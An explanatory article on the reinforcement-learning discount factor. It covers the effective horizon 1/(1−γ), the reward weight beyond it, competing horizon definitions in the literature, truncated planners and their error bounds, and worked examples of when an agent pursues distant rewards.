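# The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) and the weight of rewards beyond it

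## What discounting does and where 1/(1−γ) comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical scores called rewards. In much of this work, a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. As a rule of thumb, the program takes into account rewards up to about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Practitioners usually call this figure the effective horizon.

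Discounting lowers the weight of a reward a little with each step of delay but never to zero, so the effective horizon is not a cutoff, despite its name. When γ is near 1, rewards more than 1/(1−γ) steps away carry more than a third of the total weight. Whether that is enough to change what a program does depends on when the rewards arrive.

### Reward, return and the discount factor

The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment produces a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The lecture slides *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, 2023) use the example of a mouse in a maze. The state is the mouse's position, the actions are up, down, left and right, and the rewards are +1 for cheese, −1 for an electric shock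 and −10,000 for a cat.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Learning means searching for a policy that collects more reward. "More" needs a definition, though, because every policy produces a whole sequence of rewards, and one sequence may start well while another ends well. The return settles the matter by adding the sequence up, with γ shrinking each term according to its delay. If r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on, then

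return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy.

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Chi calls evaluation "myopic" when γ is near 0 and "far-sighted" when it is near 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 if it is ten steps away, 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away, and about 0.00004 if it is a thousand steps away.

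*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, first justifies discounting by noting that without it, a task with no end can have an infinite return. An agent that earned 1 per step forever would then have the same return as one that earned 2 per step forever, so the return couldn't be used to choose between them. Another reason comes from psychology and economics. Some people prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists this time preference among the things γ can represent.

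One reason to discount by the same factor at every step is that it keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. A reward always has γ times the weight of a reward one step earlier, however far away both are, so a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow, when everything in it is one step closer. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that an agent that applied some other fixed curve of weights afresh at every step could keep changing its plan.

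### Three routes to 1/(1−γ)

The shortest derivation adds up the weights to get S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Multiplying by γ gives γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is S without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100. An agent that earns the same reward r at every step therefore has a return of 100r, the same as if it earned r for 100 steps at full weight and then nothing. The claim that such an agent looks 100 steps ahead rests only on these totals being equal. The weight is spread over time quite differently in the two cases, and most mistakes with the formula come from forgetting this.

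Theorists more often derive the same figure from an upper bound on value. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the most a policy can earn is 1 at every step, and the value of any state is at most 1/(1−γ). Chi introduces the effective horizon this way. Szepesvári (2023), in *Dynamic Programming*, allows rewards of any size up to a maximum rmax, obtains the bound rmax/(1−γ), and writes H for 1/(1−γ). The symbol is apt because the total reward in a task of exactly H steps, with rewards of at most 1, is also at most H. So 1/(1−γ) plays the same role in the mathematics of endless tasks as the task's length does in finite ones.

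With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 every fiftieth step has a value of about 2, far below the upper bound of 100.

The same bound applies to discounted sums of past benefits. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) studies programs that allocate resources and must track how much each recipient has already had. A plain running total keeps growing as the program runs, and so does the number of situations the program has to distinguish. Kumar and Yeoh instead multiply the old record by a discount factor γ at each step before adding the latest benefit. If no single benefit exceeds u, the record cannot exceed u/(1−γ), however long the program runs.

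A third approach replaces discounting with a chance of stopping. After every step, the process ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent has done. The agent collects a reward t steps away only if the process survives t chances to stop, which has probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum term by term. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, works through the derivation and notes that people often mistake the discounted setting for an infinite-horizon one, although every run ends under this interpretation. The lifetime of the process follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1−γ), so a 1% chance of stopping at each step gives an average lifetime of 100 steps. "Mean horizon" is therefore a more exact name for 1/(1−γ) than "effective horizon".

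### The weight beyond the horizon

How much of the total weight falls n or more steps ahead? The weights from step n onwards are γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …, and taking out the common factor leaves γⁿ times the original sum. That comes to γⁿ/(1−γ). Dividing by the total, 1/(1−γ), gives the tail share:

tail share after n steps = γⁿ

With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, the tail share is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The share is almost the same for other values of γ near 1 when n is the mean horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is because ln γ ≈ −(1−γ), so ln(γⁿ) = n ln γ ≈ −1, and γⁿ is close to 1/e, or 36.8%. The share approaches this limit from below as γ approaches 1.

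Further out the weight falls quickly, by a factor of e for every additional mean horizon.

| Mean horizons ahead | Share of weight still to come (γ near 1) | Steps when γ = 0.99 | Exact share when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 200 | 13.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 300 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 500 | 0.66% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 1,000 | 0.0043% |

If we interpret discounting as a chance that the process stops at each step, 37% is the probability that it runs longer than its average lifetime. The mean horizon is therefore an average, not a cutoff.

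The quantity γⁿ is the weight of a reward n steps away, relative to the same reward now. It is also the share of the total weight that falls on rewards n or more steps away. The two are equal because the weights from step n onward are the whole sequence of weights multiplied by γⁿ, which is true only of geometric discounting.

These are also shares of weight, which equal shares of the return only when the reward is the same at every step. If an agent earns nothing for its first 100 steps and a steady reward afterwards, all of its return comes from beyond the mean horizon.

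Rewards beyond the effective horizon can decide what an agent does. Suppose γ is 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps, and an idealised agent always picks the action with the highest discounted return and estimates returns without error. It must commit to one of two plans. Plan A pays 1 per step for the first 100 steps, then nothing. Plan B pays nothing for the first 100 steps, then 2 per step forever. Plan A has a return of 63.4, since the first 100 steps hold 63.4% of a total weight of 100. Plan B has a return of 73.2, which is 2 times the remaining weight of 36.6. The agent therefore chooses plan B and gives up every reward inside the effective horizon. It would do so for any later payment above about 1.73 per step.

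Plan B's win depends on how long it pays and how soon it starts. If it stopped after 100 paid steps, its return would drop to 46.4 and plan A would win comfortably. If it started paying only after 500 steps, it would have to pay about 96 per step forever to match plan A. Rewards two or three mean horizons away can still outweigh nearer ones if they are moderately larger and continue for long enough. At ten mean horizons, they must be more than ten thousand times as large (plan B would have to pay about 14,700 per step). That is a strong requirement in many tasks, but it doesn't apply when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no nearer rewards to outweigh.

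### Decay time and half-life

Because γᵗ is an exponential curve, the standard descriptions of exponential decay apply to it. Physicists often describe such a curve by its time constant, the time it takes to fall to 1/e of its starting height. Writing γᵗ as e^(−t/τ) and solving for τ gives the exact decay time:

τ = 1/ln(1/γ)

The mean horizon, 1/(1−γ), slightly overstates the decay time τ. Szepesvári proves that τ never exceeds 1/(1−γ), using the fact that the logarithm of 1 + x is at most x. Expanding the logarithm one term further shows that the gap is about half a step when γ is near 1. For γ = 0.99, the decay time is 99.5 steps and the mean horizon is 100, a negligible difference. For γ = 0.5, the difference is proportionally large, at 1.44 steps against 2.

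The half-life differs more from 1/(1−γ) than the decay time does. It is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Solving γᵗ = 1/2 gives t = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is 0.693 times the decay time. Since γⁿ is also the share of the total weight from step n onward, half the total weight falls before the half-life and half after it. For a process that stops with probability 1−γ at each step, the half-life is the median lifetime, up to rounding, and 1/(1−γ) is the mean. The mean is higher because a minority of very long runs pulls it up.

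| γ | Decay time 1/ln(1/γ) | Mean horizon 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Weight beyond the mean horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 10 | 6.6 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 100 | 69 | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 1,000 | 693 | 36.8% |

The size of a change in γ is a poor guide to its effect on the horizons in the table. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes every horizon ten times as long, while the much larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only eight steps to the mean horizon. It therefore helps to convert γ into steps before discussing it, provided that everyone uses the same conversion.

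### One discount factor, several horizons

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) says that 1/(1−γ) is "commonly referred to as the effective horizon", and justifies the name by its being proportional to the number of steps over which discounting halves a reward. The ratio of this half-life to 1/(1−γ) is only approximately constant. It is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.69 from γ = 0.99 upwards, so the justification holds well when γ is near 1 and the horizon is long, but less well for smaller γ.

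Hutter gives the same name to a different quantity. For discount weights of almost any shape, he defines the effective horizon as the number of steps until at most half of the remaining weight is left. For geometric discounting, this is the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Half is an arbitrary choice, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaces it with any leftover fraction ε. Hutter's table lists 1/(1−γ) as the "quasi-horizon", which is all the remaining weight divided by the weight of the current step. The table's formulas are the ones to use, because the paper's introduction gives the effective horizon as roughly ln(1/γ), which is inverted. For γ = 0.99 that would be about a hundredth of a step, and it would shrink as γ rose.

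The distinction between the quasi-horizon and the half-weight horizon matters less for geometric weights, where one is a nearly fixed multiple of the other, than for other weights. If an agent gives full weight to every step up to a known final step and no weight after that, its quasi-horizon is the number of steps left and its half-weight horizon is half that. For one very slowly falling discount curve in Hutter's table, the half-weight horizon at step k grows roughly as k², while the quasi-horizon grows only as k ln k. At step 1,000, the half-weight horizon is about a million steps and the quasi-horizon about seven thousand.

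Hutter also remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 10 to 20 cycles (his word for steps) ahead. His two measures, the half-life of 13.5 steps and the quasi-horizon of 20, both fall in that range. But the remark is too strong for an exact maximiser, because steps 20 and beyond still hold 36% of the weight. An endless stream of rewards starting at step 20 needs to be only about 1.8 times as large per step to outweigh a steady reward over all the earlier steps.

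A smaller disagreement is about where to start counting. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models a decision maker with a random lifetime and counts that lifetime from zero, leaving out the first step, so the mean is γ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.95 that is 19 periods, where most others would have 20.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, depart furthest from the usual figure. They studied how the best size for a neural network depends on the computing power available to train it, and whether the task's horizon affects the answer. One of their environments shows the network a handwritten digit at each step and gives a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Labels don't affect later digits, so the best policy is to label each digit correctly, whatever the value of γ. Raising γ only makes the training algorithm credit each label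 with more of the unrelated rewards that follow it. The experimenters could therefore lengthen the horizon without changing the best policy.

Hilton and colleagues used γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), where h is a "horizon length" ranging from 1 to 256. They chose this formula so that the geometric discount weights would have the same centre of mass, or average delay, as a flat window covering delays from 0 to h−1. The average delay is γ/(1−γ) for the geometric weights and (h−1)/2 for the flat window. Setting these equal gives h = 2/(1−γ) − 1, which is nearly twice the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) when γ is close to 1.

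The factor of two comes from the long, thin tail of the geometric weights. For γ = 0.99, the weights have the same total as a flat window of 100 steps, but their average delay is 99 steps, compared with 49.5 for the window. A flat window must be 199 steps long to have an average delay of 99. The 100-step window preserves the size of the return from a steady reward, and the 199-step window preserves the average delay, so the right comparison depends on the purpose.

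| Quantity | Formula | When γ = 0.99 | Name in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 69 | "effective horizon" (Hutter) |
| Mean lifetime counted from zero | γ/(1−γ) | 99 | "mean lifetime" (*Rationally Biased Learning*) |
| Mean horizon | 1/(1−γ) | 100 | "effective horizon" (Chen and colleagues, Chi, Szepesvári); "quasi-horizon" (Hutter) |
| Flat window with the same centre of mass | 2/(1−γ) − 1 | 199 | "horizon length" (Hilton and colleagues) |

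A γ of 0.99 can thus be reported as a horizon of 69, 100 or 199 steps. This difference doesn't matter in much of the theoretical literature. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat 1/(1−γ) as one measure of a problem's difficulty, along with the number of states and the number of actions, and study how the amount of data an algorithm needs grows with each. Their notation for this growth omits constant factors, so defining the horizon to be twice as long would not change the growth rate.

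The constant matters a good deal for predicting what an agent will do. Suppose a paper gives an agent's horizon as 200 steps but doesn't state γ. If the 200 is a half-life, γ is about 0.9965 and half of the total weight lies beyond step 200. On the usual convention, γ is 0.995 and 37% of the weight lies beyond that step. On the convention of Hilton and colleagues, γ is about 0.990 and the share is 13.5%.

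## A planner that stops looking after a fixed number of steps

An agent that has a model of its environment can plan by working out where different actions lead before taking one. A discounted return can include infinitely many rewards, so many planners count only those from the first T steps. Unlike the effective horizon, T is a real cutoff, and the planner's designer has to choose it.

Planning only 1/(1−γ) steps ahead is too short for an accurate plan, because more than a third of the discount weight lies beyond that point when γ is near 1.

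### Bounding the rewards that the planner leaves out

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how large T has to be. They were designing an algorithm that learns to act in an unknown environment, and they wanted to prove that it needs only a limited number of actions and a limited amount of computing. They assume that the expected reward at every step lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. The symbol ε stands for the largest error they will accept, in the same units as the return. Their Lemma 2 states that if

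T ≥ ln(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

then the first T steps of any policy, from any starting state, yield a return at most ε below the policy's full return. Kearns and Singh call the right-hand side the ε-horizon time. "Absolute ε-horizon" is a more specific name, because ε here is an amount of return and not a fraction of it.

The proof takes one sequence of rewards at a time. A planner that stops after T steps leaves out γᵀr_T + γᵀ⁺¹r_{T+1} + … None of these rewards is negative, so leaving them out can only lower the return. None of them exceeds Rmax either, and the weights from step T onwards add up to γᵀ/(1−γ), so

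omitted return ≤ Rmax·γᵀ/(1−γ)

The omitted return is therefore at most ε whenever

γᵀ ≤ ε(1−γ)/Rmax

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T ≥ ln(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ)

Since the bound holds for every sequence of rewards, it also holds for the average over all the sequences that a policy might produce.

The formula in the lemma has 1−γ where the exact formula has ln(1/γ), and Kearns and Singh make the change without comment. The change is safe because the decay time 1/ln(1/γ) is never longer than the mean horizon 1/(1−γ), so T can only get longer, and a longer T leaves out less reward. When γ is near 1, the decay time and mean horizon differ by about half a step, so T grows by a fraction of about (1−γ)/2, or 0.5% for γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the exact formula gives 917 steps and the simplified one about 921. For γ = 0.5 the increase is 39%, but T only goes from 8 steps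 to 11.

RL Theory's *Introductions*, lecture notes for a University of Alberta course, gives the exact formula and then the simplified one. The relative difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1, not faster than 1−γ as the notes state. This error does no harm in practice. The notes also call both formulas the "effective horizon", which adds to the confusion over names.

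Just before the lemma, Kearns and Singh write that a policy's return approaches its full value after T ≈ 1/(1−γ) steps. This gives only the rough scale of T because it leaves out a logarithmic factor. Their main theorem shows that the algorithm's running time is polynomial in 1/(1−γ), among other quantities, and a logarithmic factor doesn't change whether a bound is polynomial. The factor does matter when setting T for an actual planner. In the example with γ = 0.99, including it raises T from 100 steps to 921.

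### Absolute and relative error

A shorter formula, ln(1/ε)/(1−γ), is also called a horizon. It approximates the relative ε-horizon, the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this the ε-effective horizon. With geometric discounting, the fraction remaining after k steps is γᵏ, which falls to ε or below after log_γ ε steps, rounded up. In natural logarithms, log_γ ε is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), and replacing ln(1/γ) with 1−γ gives the shorter formula.

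For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the relative ε-horizon is about 461 steps, half the absolute one. The absolute horizon is about 460 steps longer because its formula includes the term ln(1/(1−γ)). The discount weights add up to 100, so the 1% left after 461 steps is still a weight of about 1. An agent that earned 1 at every later step would collect a return of about 1 from those steps, 100 times the permitted error of 0.01. Reducing that return to 0.01 takes about another 460 steps.

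Using the short formula for an absolute error is therefore a mistake, because the true error can be 1/(1−γ) times the stated one, and this factor grows as γ rises. At γ = 0.999, a planner with a stated error of 0.01 could be missing a return of 10.

The short formula is correct in the thesis because the thesis scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and divides every return by the total remaining weight, so no value can exceed 1. On that scale, a fraction ε of the weight can contribute at most ε to the value, and the relative and absolute horizons are the same. The formula is wrong for ordinary returns, which can be as large as Rmax/(1−γ).

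A formula for the horizon can also contain a factor of 1/(1−γ) that isn't written out. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) sets a truncated horizon of ln(4Vmax/ε)/(1−γ), where Vmax is the largest possible return from any state. If rewards can reach Rmax at every step, Vmax is Rmax/(1−γ), so the logarithm includes the factor. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and Vmax = 100, the formula gives 1,060 steps rather than 921, because the proof allows truncation to contribute an error of at most ε/4.

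In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the choice of tolerance determines which of the two horizons sets the step limit. Proximal policy optimisation is a widely used learning algorithm that collects runs of experience and improves its policy from them. Some environments cut each run off at an artificial limit, which biases the returns computed for steps near the end. The paper lets runs continue past that limit until the bound Rmax·γⁿ/(1−γ), where n is the number of extra steps, falls to a chosen tolerance. The extension has to be this long because even the last step before the old limit needs a nearly complete return. The tolerance depends on the scale of returns in each environment. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and the tolerance is 1% of that return, n is 459 steps, which is the relative horizon. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would require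 917 steps.

The table gives the horizons for three discount factors, using the simplified formulas and ε = 0.01.

| γ | Mean horizon | Relative ε-horizon | Absolute ε-horizon, Rmax = 1 | Absolute ε-horizon, Rmax = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 46 | 69 | 207 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 461 | 921 | 2,303 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,605 | 11,513 | 25,328 |

When γ = 0.99, raising Rmax from 1 to one million extends the absolute ε-horizon only from 921 to about 2,303 steps, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of Rmax. Making Rmax ten times larger or ε ten times smaller adds 230 steps, the time it takes discounting to shrink a reward tenfold. Only the ratio Rmax/ε matters, so measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the horizon if ε is converted too.

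Because T grows only logarithmically with Rmax, allowing for much larger rewards adds few steps, but the designer still has to know how large rewards can get. Rmax is the largest expected reward that could occur at any step, including steps the planner will never examine. If there is no such maximum, no finite T guarantees an error below ε. If the designer sets Rmax to 1 because every reward seen so far was at most 1, the guarantee fails if a much larger reward lies beyond step T.

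A fixed T also depends on geometric discounting, which keeps the horizon the same length at every step. In one of the other cases the thesis works out, the weight of step t falls as 1/t², and an agent at step t has to look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight. That distance grows with t, reaching about 99,000 steps at step 1,000, so any fixed T eventually becomes too short.

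### What the planner can lose

Lemma 2 compares a policy's T-step return with its full return. It also leads to a guarantee for a planner that finds the policy with the highest T-step return. The best policy overall has a T-step return within ε of its full return, and the planner's policy does at least as well over those T steps. Later rewards can't be negative, so the planner's full return is within ε of the optimum whatever it does after step T.

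*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves the same result for a planner that has to choose an endless series of tests. The planner computes the best choices only for an initial stretch and can make any choices after that. The exact formula above gives the required length of the stretch, with the largest possible loss per round in place of Rmax.

If rewards can be negative, those after step T can lower the return as well as raise it. Kearns and Singh add a constant to every reward so that none is negative. When rewards run from −1 to 1, this doubles Rmax, which adds 69 steps to T for γ = 0.99.

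Planners usually take only the first action of a T-step plan, then look at the new state and plan T steps again. If their calculations are exact and rewards are non-negative, replanning doesn't increase the possible loss. After one action, the planner still has the remaining T−1 steps of its old plan, and adding a step to that plan can't make it worse, so its actual return never falls below the T-step return it computed at the start.

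A planner with T = 921 can therefore ignore every goal that yields reward only after 921 steps and still be within 0.01 of the optimal return. This holds for any number of such goals, as long as their combined reward never exceeds 1 per step.

The guarantee covers the value of the planner's behaviour but not which actions it takes. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 0.005 now, with nothing ever after, and an option that gives nothing for 921 steps and then 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the second option has a discounted return of 0.00955, so the exact maximiser takes it. A planner that looks 921 steps ahead finds no reward in the second option and takes the 0.005. It loses less than 0.005 of discounted return, which is well within the tolerance. Yet it acts differently from the exact maximiser at the first step and gives up a reward of 1 per step forever, the largest the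 environment offers.

For sufficiently large T, planning over the first T steps maximises the return only to within ε, although RL Theory says that the return "is maximized already" over those steps. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) is more precise. It chooses T so that 2γᵀ/(1−γ) is at most ε and concludes that the recommended action is within 2ε of optimal, so other actions may be slightly better.

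The planner is certain to choose the optimal action only if that action beats every alternative by more than ε, because truncation can lower an action's computed value by at most ε and can never raise it. When the gap is smaller, which action is best can depend on rewards beyond step T. An absolute tolerance is also of little use when the values themselves are small. In the example above, even the best option is worth less than 0.01, so choosing at random would also meet the guarantee.

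### Why planners want T to be short

In small environments, planning further ahead takes little computation, so the designer could set T to 10,000 and ignore the rewards after that. Kearns and Singh use value iteration, which finds the best action in every state with one step to go, uses those results to find the best action with two steps to go, and so on up to T steps. For N states, the number of operations grows as N²T, so doubling T only doubles the work. An environment with 1,000 states and T = 921 needs roughly a billion basic operations for each available action, which an ordinary computer can manage.

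Value iteration has to visit every state, but many environments have too many states to list. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a planner whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

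From the current state, the planner tries each of the k available actions C times in the simulator, which gives kC next states. It repeats this from each of those states until the tree reaches depth T, and assigns the states at the bottom a value of zero. It then works back up the tree, valuing each action at its reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled next states, and each state at the value of its best action. At the top, it takes the action with the highest value, observes the real next state and builds a new tree.

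The running time grows as (kC)ᵀ. Kearns and colleagues illustrate the tree with two actions and three samples per action, so every state has six successors. Even with so few successors, the tree has about 60 million states at depth 10 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ at depth 20. At depth 100, the mean horizon for γ = 0.99, the number of states has 78 digits.

The proof requires an even deeper tree and more samples because errors accumulate. Sampling gives the planner only estimates, so it may choose a slightly inferior action at every step. Kearns and colleagues show that if each choice falls short by up to Δ, the total loss can reach Δ/(1−γ), which is 100 times Δ for γ = 0.99. To keep the total within ε, they limit the sampling error to ε(1−γ)²/4. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, Rmax = 1 and two actions, their formulas give a tree 1,971 steps deep, with about 3 × 10²² samples per action at every state in it.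 No computer could run that, but the theorem is valuable because it shows that the computation per decision does not depend on the number of states.

Kearns and colleagues prove that no algorithm with access only to a simulator can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Their proof uses an environment shaped like a binary tree, with one reward hidden at a random leaf. Nothing along the way hints at where the reward is, so a planner has to search a large share of the leaves to find it. The tree has depth log_γ ε, which is the relative horizon. The shorter formula applies because the tree contains a single reward (taken as 1), not an endless stream of them. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the tree has more than 10¹³⁷ leaves.

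Many tasks are much easier than this. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for another quantity, which measures how hard a particular task is and doesn't come from γ. When the only reward follows one exact sequence of actions, as in the binary tree, this measure equals the length of the task. In another of the paper's examples, the task lasts 50 steps but the measure is at most 10.2.

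Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree less important, so the planner can take fewer samples there. One such scheme cuts the running time to its square root. The planner can also merge identical states at the same depth. If it can reach only N₀ different states, no level of the tree has more than N₀ states, and the computation is again proportional to T.

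Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, go further by having all the actions at a given depth share one set of sampled next states, so the number of states per level no longer multiplies with depth. The planner weights each sampled state by how likely an action is to lead there, compared with how likely the sampling was to produce it. For a finite set of actions and exact values at the final level, they prove that the number of samples need grow only as T⁵, apart from logarithmic factors, rather than exponentially. Their proof requires the actions' likely outcomes to overlap, so that the shared states are useful for all of them. The binary tree violates this condition because every action there leads to a different state. Even when the condition holds, a full ε-horizon remains out of practical reach when γ is 0.99, since T⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁴ for T = 921 and the bound multiplies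 it by further factors for accuracy.

A planner can also use a smaller T if it estimates the value of the states at the bottom of the tree instead of treating them as worthless. Kearns and colleagues mention that a planner can start from such an estimate if it has one. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes the estimate in its algorithm, but sets it to zero by default. If every estimate is within e of the true optimal value, the cutoff causes an error of at most γᵀe at the top of the tree, instead of γᵀRmax/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, returns of up to 100 and estimates accurate to within 1, a depth of 459 steps gives about the same error bound as 917 steps without the estimates.

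The estimates let a planner of this sort take rewards beyond step T into account. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman use the approach in a simulated robot-arm task, where their planner looks 20 steps ahead. It values the states at the end by simulating the rewards a simple hand-designed controller would collect from there, for at most 50 steps per simulation. The planner did better than the controller alone at every computing budget they tested.

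## A single large reward a thousand steps away

A planner with a fixed cutoff ignores every reward beyond it. An exact maximiser counts all rewards, so it pursues a distant one whenever its discounted value exceeds the discounted losses incurred in reaching it. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a single prize of 1,000 lies 1,000 steps away, ten times the mean horizon. The exact maximiser will give up almost no immediate reward for it. But it will accept a penalty of 1 per step to reach the prize from up to 238 steps away, and if there is no penalty, it will head for the prize from any distance.

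### What the prize is worth now

A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. The present value of the prize is therefore

1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.043

and the agent won't give up a reward of 0.05 now to secure it. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) start counting one step later, so that a reward k steps ahead has a weight of γᵏ⁻¹. That raises the value from 0.0432 to 0.0436 and leaves the decision the same.

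The agent will accept a larger total penalty if it is spread over the steps before the prize, because the agent discounts later penalties as well as the prize. A penalty of c at each of the 1,000 steps before the prize has a discounted total of almost exactly 100c, which equals 0.043 when c is about 0.0004. The undiscounted total is then 0.43, ten times the largest single penalty the agent would accept immediately.

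A stream of 1 per step that begins at step 1,000 and never ends is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰/(1−0.99), or about 0.004, at step 0. That is a tenth of the value of the prize, although the stream's undiscounted total eventually exceeds any fixed sum. At step 1,000 the whole stream is worth 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the agent values it the same as a single reward of 100 at that step.

A tiny permanent reward nearby can outweigh a much larger one far away. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) compares staying at a place that gives a reward of Δ per step for ever with travelling t steps to a place that gives 1 per step for ever. Staying is worth Δ/(1−γ) and travelling is worth γᵗ⁻¹/(1−γ), so the agent should travel if γᵗ⁻¹ is greater than Δ. For a journey of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, Δ has to be below 0.000044. The paper's proof uses the fact that for any Δ below 1, some γ makes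 the journey worthwhile, but that γ may have to be very high. For a journey of 1,000 steps, the mean horizon has to be about 1,440 steps if Δ is 0.5 and about 9,500 if Δ is 0.9.

### The break-even distance

Now suppose the agent has to travel to the prize, at a cost of c per step, and can stay where it is for nothing. If the prize R is n steps away, the agent pays c at steps 0 to n−1 and collects R at step n. The weights of the first n steps add up to (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), so the agent sets out if γⁿR > c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). Solving for n gives the break-even condition:

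n < ln(1 + R(1−γ)/c) / ln(1/γ)

With R = 1,000, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is ln 11 / 0.01005, or 238.6. The agent sets out if it is at most 238 steps away, or 2.4 mean horizons. At 238 steps, the discounted reward is 91.4 and the discounted step penalties total 90.9. At 239 steps, the discounted reward falls to 90.5, which is less than the total penalty, so the agent does not set out.

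For a given γ, the break-even distance depends only on how large the prize is compared with the cost per step.

| Prize divided by cost per step | Farthest starting point, γ = 0.99 | In mean horizons | Farthest starting point without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 steps | 0.09 | 9 steps |
| 100 | 68 | 0.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 238 | 2.4 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 459 | 4.6 | 9,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 916 | 9.2 | 999,999 |

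The agent will travel nine mean horizons for a large enough prize but less than one for a small prize, so the mean horizon is not a fixed limit on how far it will go. In the top row, discounting hardly matters because the cost alone rules out a longer journey. Further down, each tenfold increase in the prize adds about 229 steps to the distance the agent will travel. At a cost of 1 per step, the prize would have to be about 2.3 million for the agent to travel 1,000 steps.

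The break-even distance also grows more slowly than the mean horizon. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the mean horizon ten times as long, but the agent then sets out for the prize of 1,000 from at most 692 steps away, less than three times the previous distance. No value of γ would make it set out from 1,000 steps away, because the step penalties would cancel the prize even without discounting.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested a similar choice with a planner that had an exact model of its environment and looked ten steps ahead. At every step it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move on and get nothing. Six moves in a row earned 1,000, after which the planner could start again. With γ at 0.4 or below, the planner always took the 4. At 0.6 or above it always went for the 1,000. At 0.5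 it switched erratically between the two, and Lamont and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate search. At γ = 0.6 the mean horizon is 2.5 steps, so the planner was pursuing a reward about twice that far away. Under the paper's rules, an exact maximiser would switch at about γ = 0.36, so the program either undervalued the prize or counted an extra step of delay.

The agent may not know how far away the prize is. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies a searcher that follows a smell to its source and can't predict when it will arrive. If the searcher loses 1 at every step until it arrives, its expected return is

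((1+R)·E[γᵀ] − 1)/(1−γ)

where T is the arrival time and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The formula scales the prize by 1−γ, so a prize of 1,000 becomes R = 10 when γ is 0.99. When the distance is certain, the return is positive if γⁿ is greater than 1/11, which is the break-even condition again.

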